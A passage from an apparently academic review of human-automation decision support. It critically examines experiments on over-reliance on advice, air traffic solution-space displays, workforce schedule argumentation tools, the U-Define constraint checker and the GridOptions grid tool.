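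The calculation also helps interpret the results of the second phase. If participants with situation information accepted, say, 95% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, they would agree with the computer in 73% of cases and be correct in 81%. Their agreement would be well above the "ideal" 60%, even though they would make much better decisions than the computer.

The researchers also use agreement before the advice as a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness, but two people can both decide to abort for different reasons, one because of a dust storm and the other because of a misread chart. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify an increase in awareness, since they had no way to measure it in participants who neither saw the situation nor marked the charts. They infer it from performance, arguing that high-performing teams have a shared understanding,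 so the better performance can be attributed to greater awareness. But performance could also have improved because people spent longer on each case or because of the computer's correct verdict on the conditions. SAGAT-style freeze questions would have measured awareness directly.

### Levels of detail, and a comparison with explanations

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) briefly summarises a third experiment, in which some participants saw more abstract versions of the situation screens and others saw more detailed ones. Task performance, shared situation awareness and trust were much the same at each level, and the researchers conclude that the benefit remains even if the information is abstract or overwhelmingly detailed. If so, designers could use a short status line, which takes up less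 of the screen than a full weather map. However, the summary gives no figures, and a lack of significant differences between small groups is weak evidence that the levels are equally good. Three topics on a Mars mission are also much less to take in than the state of a power grid, so we can infer little from the result about how much detail an operator can handle.

The fourth experiment compared situation information with explanations. It used data from 180 participants and an adviser that was again right 60% of the time. The four conditions were situation information alone, an explanation alone, both, and neither. The explanation was one sentence, shown with the recommendation, that cited two or three figures of merit as the reason for it. When the recommendation was wrong, the sentence still supported it, but the cited charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so a participant who checked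 them could find the error.

In this experiment, Srivastava and Feigh counted correct decisions as well as agreement with the computer. About 70% of final decisions were correct without help, compared with about 80% with situation information, an explanation or both. Each kind of help was significantly better than none, but the differences between them were not significant. Final agreement did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.11), so measuring agreement alone would have missed the improvement in correct decisions.

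Marking the charts had no significant effect on any agreement measure in the first two phases. In this experiment's analysis of correct decisions, marking had a *p*-value of 0.014, although the paper's text reports that only the kind of help had a significant effect. The paper does not give the size of the difference, so this is only a hint that checking a proposal against its limits, one figure at a time, can improve decisions. In the first phase, the combined effect of marking the charts and answering questions about the situation on agreement before the advice was far from significant (*p* = 0.52). The analysis therefore does not support the suggestion in that phase's slides that the combination weakened performance.

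Srivastava and Feigh conclude that situation information reduces over-reliance more than explanations do. They base this on sway, their measure of how often people changed their decision to match the computer's. Sway was slightly higher with an explanation alone than with situation information. But like agreement, sway doesn't distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice. The paper reports a *p*-value far below 0.0001, but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to about 0.02. The test also covers all four conditions at once, so it does not show that situation information and explanations differ from each other.

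The data for two of the four conditions, no help and situation information alone, came from the earlier experiments. The researchers recruited new participants only for the two conditions with explanations, so participants were not randomly assigned between the old and new conditions, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The published pass marks for training also differ. According to the slides, participants had to make two correct decisions in the last three practice rounds and pass a test on the situation screens, while the 2024 paper gives the pass mark as five correct decisions out of six. If the researchers raised the pass mark between experiments, the participants who saw explanations may have been better at the task from the start.

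Even so, the comparison gives designers a reason to consider situation information when explanations are expensive or a supplier wants to keep its model confidential. Other explanations might still work better than situation information, since the one tested was a weak form, a single sentence defending the recommendation. Miller's evaluative AI, for example, would also have presented the evidence against landing.

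### Online participants, scripted advice and no deadline

The participants in these experiments differ from operators in ways that could change the results in either direction. An experienced grid operator already knows much of what a situation screen would show, so the screen may add less. But an operator also knows better what to do with the information, so it could be more useful. The online participants also had little at stake.

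Srivastava and Feigh report that people who had neither situation information nor an explanation completed a trial in roughly three seconds on average. If that figure is right, they spent at most half a second or so on each of the six charts while also making two decisions, so they can hardly have checked the trajectory. The other conditions may have helped partly by slowing people down, in which case any task that made them stop and look would have helped. Professional operators may not need slowing down as much.

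Srivastava and colleagues scripted the advice, which was necessary for counting errors, but they made the errors unusually frequent and easy enough for novices to detect. They also made the computer fail in one kind of weather, which gave anyone who saw the weather a consistent clue. This is the predictable kind of failure that St. John and colleagues wanted displays to reveal. No control room would keep a tool that was wrong in four cases out of ten, and ten trials are too few to study over-reliance on a tool that is nearly always right. At an error rate of 2%, about 82% of participants would see no wrong recommendations (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

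Participants also had no deadline. Every form of help made the task take longer, and marking the six charts added most of the extra time. A dispatcher with only a few minutes may have to skip either the situation screens or the charts. The experiments do not show which to skip, or whether people under pressure would look at the screens if they did not have to answer a question.

### Whether the order makes a difference

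The 2023 paper describes its technique as structuring the order in which people see the situation and the recommendation, but its experiments did not vary that order. Every participant, including those in the control group, made a decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. The groups differed in whether they saw the situation at all. The results support giving people information about the situation, but they do not show that it works better when shown before the recommendation than alongside it. Testing that would require giving every group the same information and varying only when the recommendation appears.

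Requiring all participants to decide before seeing the advice may also have affected the comparison. This is an example of what interface researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, intuitive acceptance. The control group had this protection, but an operator whose screen opens with "Switch at substation A: feasible" does not. In an ordinary control room, operators could therefore over-rely on advice more than the control group did. Situation information could make more of a difference there, or less if operators don't have to look at it before accepting the advice.

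*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) comes closer to comparing the two approaches in real work. It studied how professional pilots handle diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport to land at. It compared a system centred on recommendations with "continuous support", which helps pilots work forward from the situation to a decision. The researchers discussed their scenarios with a focus group of four pilots, then ran the study with 32 others in a realistic setting. Continuous support helped the pilots reason forward and think more about matters beyond the system's limits. They also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, although the recommendations could disrupt their forward reasoning. The participants' comments suggested that designers should focus more on helping pilots gather information quickly and less on recommending an airport.

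The finding about thinking beyond the system's limits is the most relevant to the constraint check, because an operator who is already thinking about the wider situation is more likely to remember an unmodelled constraint. The participants were also professionals, unlike those in the Mars experiments. But operators who consider more factors may still miss a faulty proposal, and faster decisions are an improvement only if they are at least as good.

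In a University of Munich doctoral dissertation on AI decision support, Zhang reaches a conclusion close to that of the Georgia Tech researchers. He argues that recommendations can be useful but should come only at the end of the decision process. To follow this advice, designers have to know how operators reach their decisions, because otherwise they cannot tell when the process ends.

In the grid example, before showing the proposed switching, the screen at 15:30 could show the newest forecast, the flows on the neighbouring lines and the work planned at nearby substations, and prompt the operator to say which equipment is available. An operator who has just read that a crew is working in the substation will probably recognise the problem as soon as the proposal appears. If this takes five minutes, the operator still has more than two hours before the switching must begin, and 25 minutes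 before the last moment to start the fallback plant. After an unplanned outage with a five-minute limit, the same procedure would use all the time, so the recommendation would have to appear at once, with the most important facts beside it.

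## Controlled experiments: tools for checking plans against constraints

In the Mars-landing experiments, participants compared six charts with shaded limits and judged the trajectory themselves. Other tools do more of the checking by drawing the limits around a proposed action, naming the rule that a plan breaks or suggesting a better plan. Researchers have tested such tools with air traffic controllers, employees of a scheduling software company and people planning weddings or building work. Each tool can check only the limits that somebody has given it, so the experiments provide more evidence about known constraints than about unmodelled ones.

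### Solution-space displays: every safe heading and speed

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Mulder and colleagues used a work domain analysis to develop a solution-space display for pilots, and there is also a version for controllers. When the controller clicks on an aircraft, a ring appears around it. Direction from the centre represents the aircraft's heading, and distance from the centre represents its speed. Coloured zones cover every combination of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another one. A proposed solution appears as an arrow, and the controller can see whether its tip lies inside a zone.

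The shape of a zone follows from simple geometry. Suppose that aircraft A is a distance *d* from aircraft B, and that both keep their heading and speed. Seen from B, A moves in a straight line in the direction of its relative velocity, **v**_A − **v**_B. If this line makes an angle θ with the line of sight from A to B, A will pass B at a distance of *d* sin θ. With a required separation of *R*, the aircraft get too close if *d* sin θ < *R*, which means that

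θ < arcsin(*R*/*d*).

For *R* = 5 and *d* = 20 nautical miles, the limit is arcsin(0.25), or 14.5 degrees on either side of the line of sight. At 40 miles it is only 7.2 degrees, so distant aircraft produce narrower zones. Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, show how the display uses this result:

1. It marks the wedge of relative velocities that would lead to a loss of separation.
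2. It shifts the wedge by B's velocity. This converts relative velocities into velocities that A itself can fly.
3. It cuts off everything below A's minimum speed or above its maximum speed.

The display repeats this for every other aircraft nearby, and the space left over is safe.

In an invented example, B is 20 miles due east of A and flies north at 300 knots. A flies north-east at 500 knots, which breaks down into 400 knots eastward and 300 knots northward. The northward speeds cancel out, so A is heading straight for B and would reach it in three minutes. A tool could propose several turns:

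| Proposal for A | Angle from the line of sight | Closest distance | On the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present heading | 0° | 0 miles | Inside the zone |
| Turn right by 10° | 9.4° | 3.3 miles | Inside the zone |
| Turn right by 20° | 17.9° | 6.2 miles | Outside the zone |
| Turn left by 20° | 23.5° | 8.0 miles | Outside the zone |

A controller can use this display to reject the 10-degree turn without any of the numbers. The display also shows how close a proposal is to the limit and which other headings are available, which a "feasible" label does not.

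Nunes and colleagues describe several gaps in the display. It leaves out altitude, so it can't help with a proposal to climb. It shows only the next manoeuvre, not when the aircraft should turn back towards its route. The original version didn't show how soon separation would be lost, although designers can add this with colours. A storm or a closed military area would look like free space unless the designers drew it in.

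*Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task* reports a preliminary experiment in which the display helped 12 participants with different levels of expertise find solutions faster when merging streams of traffic. The participants looked for their own solutions. To test whether the display also helps people check automated advice, an experimenter has to add such advice and make some of it wrong.

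### When the display and the advice share a wrong position

Experimenters at Delft University of Technology corrupted the data used by a solution-space display. The screen showed each aircraft's position from ground radar, but the solution-space display relied on positions that the aircraft broadcast themselves. Field studies have found broadcast positions up to 7.5 miles off, and the experimenters made one aircraft's broadcast position lag by that distance.

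Suppose that, in the invented example, B is really 7.5 miles north of its broadcast position. A would then pass it at 7.5 miles without turning. There would be no conflict, so any proposal to solve it would fail the problem check. The left turn, which appears to leave 8 miles of separation, would leave about 1 mile. The display would still show this turn in free space because it shares the same position error as the advice.

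The error is still detectable, because each zone points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it. If the broadcast is wrong, the zone points to a place where the radar shows nothing. To make the comparison easier, one version of the display let participants click on a zone to highlight its aircraft, or hover over an aircraft to highlight its zone.

Sixteen students and staff members took part, none of them a professional controller, and half had the version with highlighting. Advice appeared for 30 seconds and took effect unless the participant rejected it. In the scenarios with the faulty broadcast, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. The researchers had told participants that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would be affected.

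In complex traffic, significantly more participants with highlighting than without it identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error (*p* = 0.046). However, the group with highlighting did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Both groups often accepted it, and only three of the 16 participants rejected all or nearly all of it.

The rules of the simulation partly explain this contrast. Participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received advice, and many accepted the advice just to get control and then steered their own way. A count of acceptances would make these people look over-reliant when they were working around the automation. The one significant improvement is weak evidence, since it comes from two groups of eight people and the experiment had many other measures. But the experiment shows that experimenters should ask participants what they think is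 wrong as well as record which button they press.

### Advice that matches a controller's own style

Controllers may also resist safe advice if they would have solved the conflict differently. Strategic conformance is the match between a system's way of solving a problem and the operator's. In an experiment, 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own way of solving the conflict (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*).

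The matching advice consisted of disguised replays of each controller's own earlier solutions. Even so, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%. A follow-up experiment with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, looked for the reason. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, considered three explanations:

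- **Inconsistency.** Each controller solved the same conflict four times, with other scenarios in between to hide the repetition. Ten of the 14 were consistent all four times according to at least one of four definitions. By a stricter standard, only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.
- **Distrust of automation.** The researchers told five experienced controllers that the advice came either from a colleague or from automation. In questionnaires, controllers viewed the human source more favourably.
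- **The display.** The nine trainees used two versions of the solution-space display, one showing the safe headings at the current speed and the other showing all speeds at once. They thought that the fuller version made the advice easier to understand.

In the simulations, the display and the match with the controller's style had only small effects. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, especially since the researchers lost part of the data for one of the five experienced controllers. The finding on consistency is more informative, because a tool can't match a style that changes from one attempt to the next.

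The largest of these experiments, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, had the same difficulty. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data of 32. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: "personal" advice based on their own solutions, "group" advice based on everyone's, and "optimised" advice that ignored their preferences. Each kind appeared with three amounts of information: a line showing the proposed heading, the line with the solution-space display, or both with a written explanation.

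The results depended on the scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice, while in one Swedish scenario the reverse was true. The researchers had too little data to train a stable personal model for each controller, so they derived the personal advice from patterns in the controllers' repeated solutions. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable.

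The amount of information had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, more information led to less favourable responses. Westin and colleagues attribute this to the separation distance. The optimised advice was based on a target of 6.6 or 7.7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and more information let controllers compare this target with the margin they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the target typically left the distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles.

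This pattern is plausible but not firmly established. If the researchers compared the two groups on all seven measures in every condition, they ran 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

The disagreements were mostly about a soft constraint, the margin above the hard limit of 5 miles. A controller who changes 10 miles to 7 gives up some of that margin for a shorter route. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust the margin themselves, which would be simpler than inferring a whole style from a few solutions. They also argue that transparency should aim to support informed decisions, even if that means less acceptance.

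These experiments measured acceptance, agreement and speed, and in the Swedish follow-up the controllers knew that all the advice would solve the conflict. The results therefore don't show whether controllers would catch unsafe advice. Matching advice to an operator's usual solution could make faults harder to catch, because the operator may look less closely at a familiar proposal.

### An argumentation tool for workforce schedules

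Workforce coordinators often have to change a finished plan because a worker is ill or a job has overrun, and they may not see what else the change affects. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025) describes a tool that Leigh, Letsios and colleagues built for this situation with Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities.

The tool treats every possible assignment, such as "worker 2 does job B", as an argument. One argument attacks another if the two are incompatible. A schedule is a set of these arguments, and it passes if it meets two conditions:

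1. No argument in the schedule attacks itself or another argument in the schedule.
2. The schedule attacks every argument outside it.

Suppose worker 1 has job A (three hours) and job B (two hours), and worker 2 has only job C (one hour). This invented example ignores travel.

**A job assigned twice or not at all.** The arguments "worker 1 does B" and "worker 2 does B" attack each other, because each job needs exactly one worker. A schedule breaks the first condition if it contains both arguments, and the second if it contains neither, because then nothing in the schedule attacks them.

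If job B needs an electrician and worker 2 isn't one, the argument "worker 2 does B" attacks itself, so any schedule that includes it breaks the first condition. The tool can explain the violation because the attack identifies the worker and the job.

If worker 2 is an electrician, moving job B would give each worker three hours instead of five and one. The tool therefore removes the attack from "worker 1 does B" on "worker 2 does B". The schedule then breaks the second condition because it no longer attacks "worker 2 does B", which is outside it, and the coordinator can see from the missing attack which job to move. If swapping two jobs would help, the tool adds an attack between the two current assignments.

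The tool uses a separate network of arguments for each kind of rule. It also accounts for travel distance, the order of each worker's jobs and equipment such as vans. Its explanations are faithful because they come from the same attacks that decide whether a schedule passes, but they leave out anything those attacks don't represent. If worker 2's van is in the garage and nobody has entered this, the tool will still recommend the move. A schedule that passes may not be the best one, because the tool looks only for single moves and swaps that would improve it.

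### The study with 28 employees

Leigh and colleagues tested the tool with 28 Terranova employees. Each of them received two sets of seven questions, one to answer by hand and the other with the tool. Most questions presented a flawed schedule to improve. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, so that a difference in difficulty between the two sets would not favour the tool:

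| Group | By hand | With the tool | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Set 1 | Set 2 | All by hand first, then the tool |
| Yellow | Set 2 | Set 1 | All by hand first, then the tool |
| Green | Set 1 | Set 2 | Alternating |
| Blue | Set 2 | Set 1 | Alternating |

Schedule accuracy measured whether the new schedule passed all the tool's tests. Cost accuracy measured whether participants gave the correct figure for the worker with the longest route or working time. Participants answered correctly 54% of the time by hand and 74% with the tool. These percentages seem to combine both kinds of accuracy, because they cover 608 answers and 28 people could have submitted at most 392 schedules. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

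Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the published *p*-values are too small because the tests treat all the answers as independent, when each person gave many of them. Some participants also left questions blank or dropped out, and the analysis counts only the questions they answered. Practice may have improved the results with the tool, because the red and yellow groups used it only after answering a whole set by hand, and no group used the tool first and then worked by hand.

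Tool users did better on all but two of the schedule questions, and those two show where such a tool can hinder its users. One asked participants to choose the best of three schedules, which was fairly easy by eye, but people with the tool had to load and compare the schedules. In the other, a job needed two instruments that belonged to different workers. The tool's suggestions went in a loop because moving the job to either worker left it without one of the instruments. A coordinator who follows such suggestions can waste time on repairs that cannot work. The solution was to move an instrument first, and only 29% of respondents submitted a correct schedule.

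Cost accuracy varied more. In one question, many people using the tool gave correct schedules but a distance of 13 instead of 26, because they left out the return journey. In another, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best available, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's criteria.

The study's main limitation is that the tool's own rules determined which schedules counted as correct. Participants using the tool could see whether their schedule passed before they submitted it, while those working by hand could not. This is a fair test of how quickly people can satisfy a known list of rules, but it can't test for constraints the tool doesn't model, because a participant who rejected a schedule for a good reason outside those rules would have been marked wrong.

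The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The tool calculated costs, drew diagrams and listed possible changes, and no group had these features without the explanations. The improvement could have come largely from the tool doing the arithmetic.

### U-Define: separate checks for hard and soft constraints

A programmer must write each kind of rule for the argumentation tool, whereas *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write their own rules in everyday language. It is designed for plans that a language model produces, such as a holiday itinerary or a building schedule. Users mark each rule as hard or soft, and the system checks the two kinds differently.

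For a hard constraint, a language model translates the user's sentence into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "X must happen before Y" or "X must happen at some point". The system translates the result back into plain English so the user can confirm or delete it. Another model converts the plan into a sequence of states. A program called a model checker then searches all these states and lists the rules the plan breaks.

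A language model rates each plan from one to five stars on the soft constraints and explains the rating. Users see three plans, starting with the one that breaks the fewest hard constraints. This order is only a rough guide, since a plan that breaks even one truly hard constraint is unacceptable.

The model checker is exact, but the translations it checks plans against can contain errors. In a test on 36 of the participants' rules, the translations were on average 83% similar in text to the researchers' own versions, which doesn't mean that 83% of the rules were right. Many of the differences were harmless variations in wording, but four translations left out part of the logic. For example, one rule required the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but the translation required only a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after dinner would pass. As with PLUTO, a plan can satisfy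 the formal constraint and still break the rule the user had in mind. The tested system ran on GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B, both from 2023, and newer models might make fewer such errors.

### What everyday users and experts did with U-Define

In the first study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions of the system in random order: with both hard and soft constraints, with only soft constraints, with only hard constraints, and with neither. Participants rated the version with both higher than the version with neither for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and they made fewer changes to fix constraints when using it.

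The full system's ratings were not significantly better than those of the version with only soft constraints. But several participants who used the soft-only version said that violations were hard to detect, and they went through extra rounds of changes to fix them. They could not rely on the judge to find the violations. One participant asked how a plan that broke some hard rules could get five stars.

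The version with only hard constraints was more rigid, and each check took about three minutes, so participants made few changes after their first plan. Some tested the checker by adding and removing a rule to see whether the plan changed. Any operator could use this sensible test, but it shows only that the system responds to the rule. Six participants were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or the checker missed a violation. One of them called the system's repeated failure to check a single rule "a deal breaker".

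Lee and colleagues did not count how many violations participants overlooked, and nobody independently checked the final plans. Fewer changes could mean that the full system produced better plans sooner, or that participants trusted the list of violations and stopped looking for others.

In the second study, six professionals used the full system for planning tasks from their own work. They included a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, an interior designer and a grant accountant. They relied much more on hard constraints than on soft ones, and when they reviewed a plan they looked mainly at the list of violated rules. Two wanted to see this list before the plan, to decide quickly whether the plan was worth reading.

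All six experts had difficulty supplying the constraints because they normally followed their tasks' many rules on "autopilot" and couldn't recall them all when the system asked. Four simplified their tasks, partly for this reason. The system also lacked ordinary professional knowledge. It took "one year" to mean 12 months when the expert meant a nine-month academic year, and it set aside a week to install a toilet, which usually takes a day.

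The checker could not check some of the rules they did enter. Temporal logic of this kind can express "paint the walls before installing the toilet", but not a budget of $3,500 or a permit that takes a month. Lee and colleagues recommend that the interface show which parts of a rule the system has formally verified and which it has not. Otherwise, a plan may have no listed violations only because the system could not check some of the rules.

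### Spotting a violation, repairing a plan or noticing a missing constraint

The experiments asked people to do different things, so success in one doesn't predict success in another.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Where they could find the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delft display with a faulty broadcast | Spot wrong advice | In a mismatch between two positions on the screen |
| Advice matched to controllers' styles | Accept, change or reject advice | In a difference from their own preference |
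| Workforce schedules | Repair a schedule | In the rules of the question and, with the tool, in its explanation |
| U-Define | State the rules, then judge and revise a plan | In the list of violations, or in the plan itself |

Software helps most with repairing plans. Once a rule is in the tool, the tool can find violations and suggest changes much faster than a person can, as the workforce study shows. Errors in the tool's own data are harder to spot. Participants in the Delft experiment were warned that errors could occur and had an independent source, the radar, on the same screen, but they still accepted much of the wrong advice.

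To notice a missing constraint, people need to compare the plan with something that isn't on the screen. None of these experiments left out a constraint on purpose and counted how many people noticed. To do so, the researchers would have had to tell participants a fact that the tool lacked, such as that a van was in the garage, and take it into account when marking the answers.

The closest evidence comes from the six professionals who used U-Define, who noticed some of the system's missing knowledge, but only after it had produced a strange result. A plan that allows a week for a toilet looks wrong to anyone who has planned a bathroom. In the invented grid example, a switching action at a closed substation looks just like one at an open substation, so nothing alerts the operator to the missing knowledge.

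The professionals' poor recall of their own rules is also a problem for tools that rely on operators to enter missing limits. If experienced people can't list their constraints when asked, an empty list of violations is weak evidence that a plan is sound. The professionals suggested templates for recurring rules, saved sets of constraints from earlier projects and automatic imports from spreadsheets. On the grid, an import from the maintenance schedule would catch the closed substation without anyone having to remember it, but the operator would still have to remember a restriction that a colleague mentioned by phone.

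## Evaluations with working operators

In most of the controlled experiments, researchers chose the task and wrote the cases. Practitioners who try a tool built for their own job can also judge whether it fits the way they work. The most fully described example is GridOptions, which proposes switching strategies to operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT. Other studies cover emergencies on a simulated grid, reports of child abuse and conflicts between trains. In most of them, researchers asked what people thought of a tool and watched how they used it, but did not establish which decisions were right.

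### GridOptions: how the search works

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where many solar parks want to connect. This version supports a safety check that operators carry out every evening using the forecasts for the next day.

The tool reconfigures nine substations. Inside a substation, lines connect to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the busbars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, which sends power along different lines and costs almost nothing. A strategy sets the configuration of all nine substations for each time step of the day.

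The number of possibilities is large even on this small grid. The tool allows at most three open couplers, which leaves 130 ways to choose the substations to split (1 + 9 + 36 + 84). If each split substation could connect its lines in ten different ways, there would be almost 88,000 configurations to consider for every time step. The tool narrows them down in five stages:

1. It calculates the line loadings for every configuration and time step, both on the intact grid and after the loss of one element. For speed, it uses the simplified DC model. It leaves out configurations in which a busbar has fewer than two lines, or in which a single loss would cut off part of the grid.
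2. It keeps configurations that stay within the line limits for a long time. After picking the one that lasts longest, it looks for the time step with the fewest options and picks the longest-lasting configuration for that one, and so on. The developers call this "Tetris selection".
3. It combines configurations into strategies. Each strategy has a cost that depends on line loading and on how much switching it needs. The tool draws the weights of these aims at random, finds the cheapest strategies for those weights, and repeats this with many other weights. It also adds strategies that keep one configuration all day.
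4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best strategy for each aim, the best on average and a few that switch least often. This leaves 20 to 30 strategies.
5. It recalculates these with the full AC model, in the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses for its operations.

A simplified, invented example shows why the weights matter. Strategy P keeps the busiest line at 98% of its limit with one round of switching, while strategy Q keeps it at 88% with three rounds. Suppose each strategy's score is its loading plus a penalty for each round of switching, and lower is better. With a penalty of 2 points, P scores 98 + 2 = 100 and Q scores 88 + 6 = 94, so Q is better. With a penalty of 10 points, P scores 108 and Q scores 118, so P is better. The tool offers both strategies because operators may prefer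 either one.

Like modelling to generate alternatives, this approach produces several good solutions. The grouping in stage 4 also ensures that the solutions differ in which substations operators have to act on, which matters to operators. An operator who knows that one of those substations is closed can choose a strategy that avoids it. Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice to operators and expect them to use what they know, "possibly including information that was not available during computation".

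The search considers line loading, the loss of single elements (including busbars) and the number of open couplers. It does not consider voltage, differences in phase angle across a switch or the grid's stability after a disturbance. The developers list all three as possible extensions and stress voltage and phase angle because these affect whether operators can close or open a coupler. The first version also does not rule out switches that nobody can operate remotely, although the screen is supposed to mark them. A proposed strategy can therefore stay within every line limit and still be impossible to carry out.

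### What operators see and how they compare strategies

Operators first see a table for the default strategy, which keeps all couplers closed. They prefer this strategy whenever it is safe. For each time step, the table gives the highest line loading on the intact grid, the highest loading after the loss of one element, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Values above a warning threshold are yellow or red.

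If the default strategy shows overloads, operators can add alternatives to the table, then sort and filter them. They can open the detailed results for a particular hour to see which lines each failure would overload, and open a drawing of each substation to see the new switch positions. In the developers' example, the default strategy would leave lines overloaded for many hours if an element failed. An alternative strategy avoids this in all but one time step, which the operator still has to solve.

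This layout suits the constraint check because it shows operators how close each strategy comes to the line limits and how much work it requires. But an outdated forecast would affect every row. The developers acknowledge that next-day forecasts usually contain errors, and they want to test strategies against real-time data.

At first, TenneT's daily tool calculated only how the strategies on a fixed shortlist would perform. The developers ran the full search offline on many past days and agreed on the shortlist with the operators, planning to update it about once a month. They did not run the full search every day because it took too long and they feared that a daily set of unfamiliar strategies would overwhelm operators, who have to understand a strategy thoroughly before using it.

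The shortlist makes checking easier because operators learn each strategy's requirements and weak points. But it reduces the benefit of a diverse search. If two substations are closed on the same day and every strategy on the list uses one of them, operators have to work out a remedy by hand, even if the full search would have found one.

### The 2025 evaluation at TenneT

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each operator had an individual session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, and worked through 11 small tasks that together made up a full analysis. For each task, the researchers recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed.

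The researchers then chose three of the eight for a further session, two who had done very well on the tasks and one who had done less well. They recorded these participants carrying out a few broader tasks in their own way. Afterwards the participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index and the tool's usability on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire.

| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
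|---|---|---|
| Success on the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators' steps | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. In the usability questionnaire, the lowest of the positive ratings was for how well the tool is integrated, at 3 to 4 out of 5. This is consistent with the developers' earlier warning that separate tools and screens can overload operators and reduce their situation awareness. In the trust questionnaire, the operators reported little experience with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them and disagreed about how much transparency they needed, but were positive about AI's potential to support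 their work.

The usability and workload scores are the least secure, because they come from only three people, two of whom the researchers picked for their skill with the tool. This kept unfamiliarity from affecting the ratings, but it also means the scores are little evidence of how operators who find the tool harder would rate it. A workload score of zero leaves no room for improvement, so it is of limited use as a baseline for later versions. The operators were also trying out tasks in a calm session, and they may rate the workload differently on a night with several problems at once.

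The recordings show a sequence of 20 steps, from opening the tool to reading the switching actions. Near the start, the operator chooses which day and version of the data to load, and every later view depends on this choice. An operator who loaded an old forecast would see tables that agreed with each other but described the wrong problem. At the end, the operator opens the substation drawing to see the exact switching actions. The three operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the strategy is familiar, but it also removes the last point at which the operator focuses on a particular substation on the screen and might remember that a crew is working there.

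### Deployment is not evidence of better decisions

GridOptions is unusual in having reached a control room, which shows that it can run on real data and that operators are willing to work with it. To show that it improves decisions, researchers would need to compare operators' choices with and without it, or at least compare the strategies operators accepted with what happened on the grid.

The developers report that, by the tool's calculations, relatively simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20% compared with doing nothing. On the invented line with 112 MW and a limit of 100 MW, a 10% cut would leave 100.8 MW, which is still over the limit, and a 20% cut would leave 89.6 MW. The developers also say that the strategies clearly improve on those that operators often consider, but they present no data for this comparison and leave a fuller analysis to a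 separate article. Even if that analysis showed that better strategies were available, it would not show that operators chose them.

Viebahn and colleagues present GridOptions as a form of evaluative AI that reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their evaluation does not test this. It contains no case in which the tool's proposals were poor, as they point out, so over-reliance could not appear. They suggest testing in future whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with poor proposals.

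### ACAT: advice after the loss of equipment

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied ACAT, an early prototype whose advice was sometimes poor. ACAT recommends how to respond when the loss of a line or transformer could push a power grid past its limits. An algorithm compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out a series of actions to reach one of them. A neural network, trained on many simulated cases, then checks whether these actions would cause new violations. The recommendation appears as text on a large monitor.

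The study had a single participant, an expert in power systems, who worked in a realistic replica of a control room at a US national laboratory. He had not seen the test network, its operations manual or ACAT before, and received one day of training. He then handled seven scenarios (three easy, three medium and one hard), each with and without ACAT, and never met the same scenario twice on one day. He had two copies of the grid simulator, one to represent the real grid and one where he could try out actions first.

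The researchers measured how long the operator took and how much he changed on the grid, using a penalty that rises with every switching action and every change in generation. They also added up any violations that remained at the end. After each run, he rated his workload and his trust in either ACAT or the written procedures. A chest strap recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats become more regular under mental strain.

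The table gives the results for the five scenarios in which the order of the runs is clear and he did not just repeat a solution he remembered. The times appear to be in seconds.

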